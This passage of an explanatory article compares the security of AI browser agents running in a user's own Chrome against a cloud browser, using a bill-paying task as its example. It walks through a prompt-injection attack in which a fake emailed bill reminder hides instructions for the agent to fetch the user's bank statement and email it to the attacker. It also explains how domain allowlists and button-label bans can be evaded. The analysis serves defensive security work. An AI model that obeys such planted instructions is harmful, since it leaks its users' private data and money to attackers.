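The vendor may also keep a record of what the agent saw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes data retention for a remote browser agent that OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI kept the agent's screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the chat, then took up to 90 days to remove them. A limited number of authorized staff and outside service providers could view this material, for example to investigate abuse. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI refers users to their general ChatGPT data settings.

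Using a local browser avoids only part of this, mainly by keeping the login cookies on the user's computer. OpenAI still stores page text and screenshots from its Chrome extension when they become part of the conversation.

### Paying a bill and filing the receipt

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to pay this month's electricity bill and file the receipt in their accounting software. The table compares OpenAI's extension in the user's everyday Chrome with its cloud browser.

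| Step | Everyday Chrome | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bill | The agent searches the user's webmail | The user names the electricity company, and the agent finds the bill in the account |
| Open the account | The user is already signed in | The user signs in, with a second factor if needed |
| Pay | The agent uses the company's payment page | ChatGPT asks for confirmation, and the user may have to finish the payment |
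| File the receipt | The agent downloads it and uploads it to the accounting site | The user signs in to the accounting site and may have to attach the file |

Using the user's everyday Chrome browser is easier, especially the first time. But to let the agent upload a file from the computer, the user has to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" for the extension, which lifts Chrome's usual block on debugging local files. The setting stays on after the upload unless the user turns it off.

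Suppose an attacker has emailed the user a fake reminder about the bill, with hidden instructions for the agent to find the user's latest bank statement and send it to the attacker. In everyday Chrome, the agent may open the reminder while searching for the bill. If the model follows the instructions, it can open the bank's site, where the user may still be signed in, and email the statement from the user's account. By default, the extension requires approval before using each new website, but that check won't interrupt the attack if the user has already given lasting approval for their webmail and bank.

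In the cloud browser, the agent doesn't read the reminder unless the user connects their email. An instruction planted on the electricity company's site could still make the agent misuse the user's account there, the accounting software, or any account left signed in from an earlier task. The agent couldn't reach the user's bank account if the user had never signed in to it in the cloud browser.

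Neither browser can show the agent whether a bill is genuine. If the user forwards the fake reminder and asks ChatGPT to pay it, the agent may send the money to the attacker in either browser. The confirmation prompt helps only if the user checks the payee and the amount.

For this task, the extra sign-ins seem worth it, because the agent needs only two accounts and an everyday profile may be signed in to dozens. The desktop app's built-in browser would offer similar separation while keeping the cookies on the user's computer. It might also work on the electricity company's site if that site blocks remote browsers, as some do.

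### A separate agent for each job

A user could go further and have one agent that only pays bills. Aram Vardanyan, founder of the browser agent company FillApp, argues in *Building Browser Agents* that general-purpose agents aren't safe to run unsupervised on logged-in accounts. He recommends specialized agents, with limits set in ordinary code that the model can't override. For example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce could contact only Salesforce and the site that holds the records.

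| Type of agent | What it can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read pages, extract data, guide the user | Can't click, type or open tabs |
| Research | Navigate, click, and type, often only in search boxes | Can't leave approved sites or use buttons labelled with words such as "send" or "delete" |
| Data entry | Fill in particular forms | Often can't leave the site |

The code can also remove private parts of a page before the model receives it. An agent that looks for job candidates on LinkedIn doesn't need the user's messages, so the code can remove the inbox. A planted instruction then can't make the model reveal those messages, as long as the filter still recognizes the inbox after LinkedIn changes its design.

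Vardanyan bases his security argument on a year of running FillApp's agent and on attacks that other researchers published. He didn't test specialized and general agents against the same attacks. He mainly measured the agent's ability to complete tasks. It completed 45 of the 53 challenges (about 85%) in WebGames, a benchmark for web agents. The best agent that the benchmark's developers tested completed about 50%, and people completed 95.7%.

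One agent with a wide range of tools attempted all the challenges, so this result doesn't show that specialization works. Vardanyan also attributes the lead partly to the underlying model. FillApp sells browser agents, so he has a commercial interest in presenting software design as the deciding factor.

COBRA's tests give better evidence about his proposed limits. They suggest that a list of allowed domains would keep a bill-paying agent out of the user's email but wouldn't stop it from cancelling their electricity contract. A ban on clicking buttons labelled "cancel" might stop it, unless the button had only an icon or was labelled "End service". LayerX's relabelled "Share" button exposed the same weakness.

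A specialized agent also lacks much of what makes a general one attractive. The bill-paying agent couldn't search for a cheaper tariff, and someone would have to reconfigure it if the user changed supplier. That work makes sense for a company that processes thousands of invoices, but less so for a person with a different errand every day. Where practical, giving the agent its own profile with only the accounts it needs would reduce the damage from a mistake in the code.

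### Convenience and the advice to avoid these browsers

Vendors have good practical reasons to let agents work in the user's own browser. OpenAI says its extension is useful on LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools, and a cloud browser may be unable to reach the internal tools. Anthropic says Claude can compare the user's open tabs and copy details from a page into a form while the user watches, but warns that Claude in Chrome is "still risky", even with its safety classifiers.

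Kohlbrenner disagrees that the convenience justifies the risk. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," he told the University of Washington. He advised even fairly knowledgeable users not to trust an agent with access to a browser containing their credentials.

That warning is narrower and better supported by the evidence than the recommendation in his paper with Roesner to avoid agentic browsers. An attacker using their main attacks would gain much less from a browser with no logins and no private data in the conversation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advises companies to limit an agent to the accounts and pages each task requires, a position between those of the vendors and the researchers.

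Some vendors' defaults have moved in the same direction. OpenClaw uses its managed browser by default, and Anthropic is adding a built-in browser to Claude Cowork, which will be the default for people who don't already use Claude in Chrome. Anthropic may have reasons besides security, since the built-in browser also saves users from installing an extension. But with either default, users no longer give the agent all their logins just to look something up.
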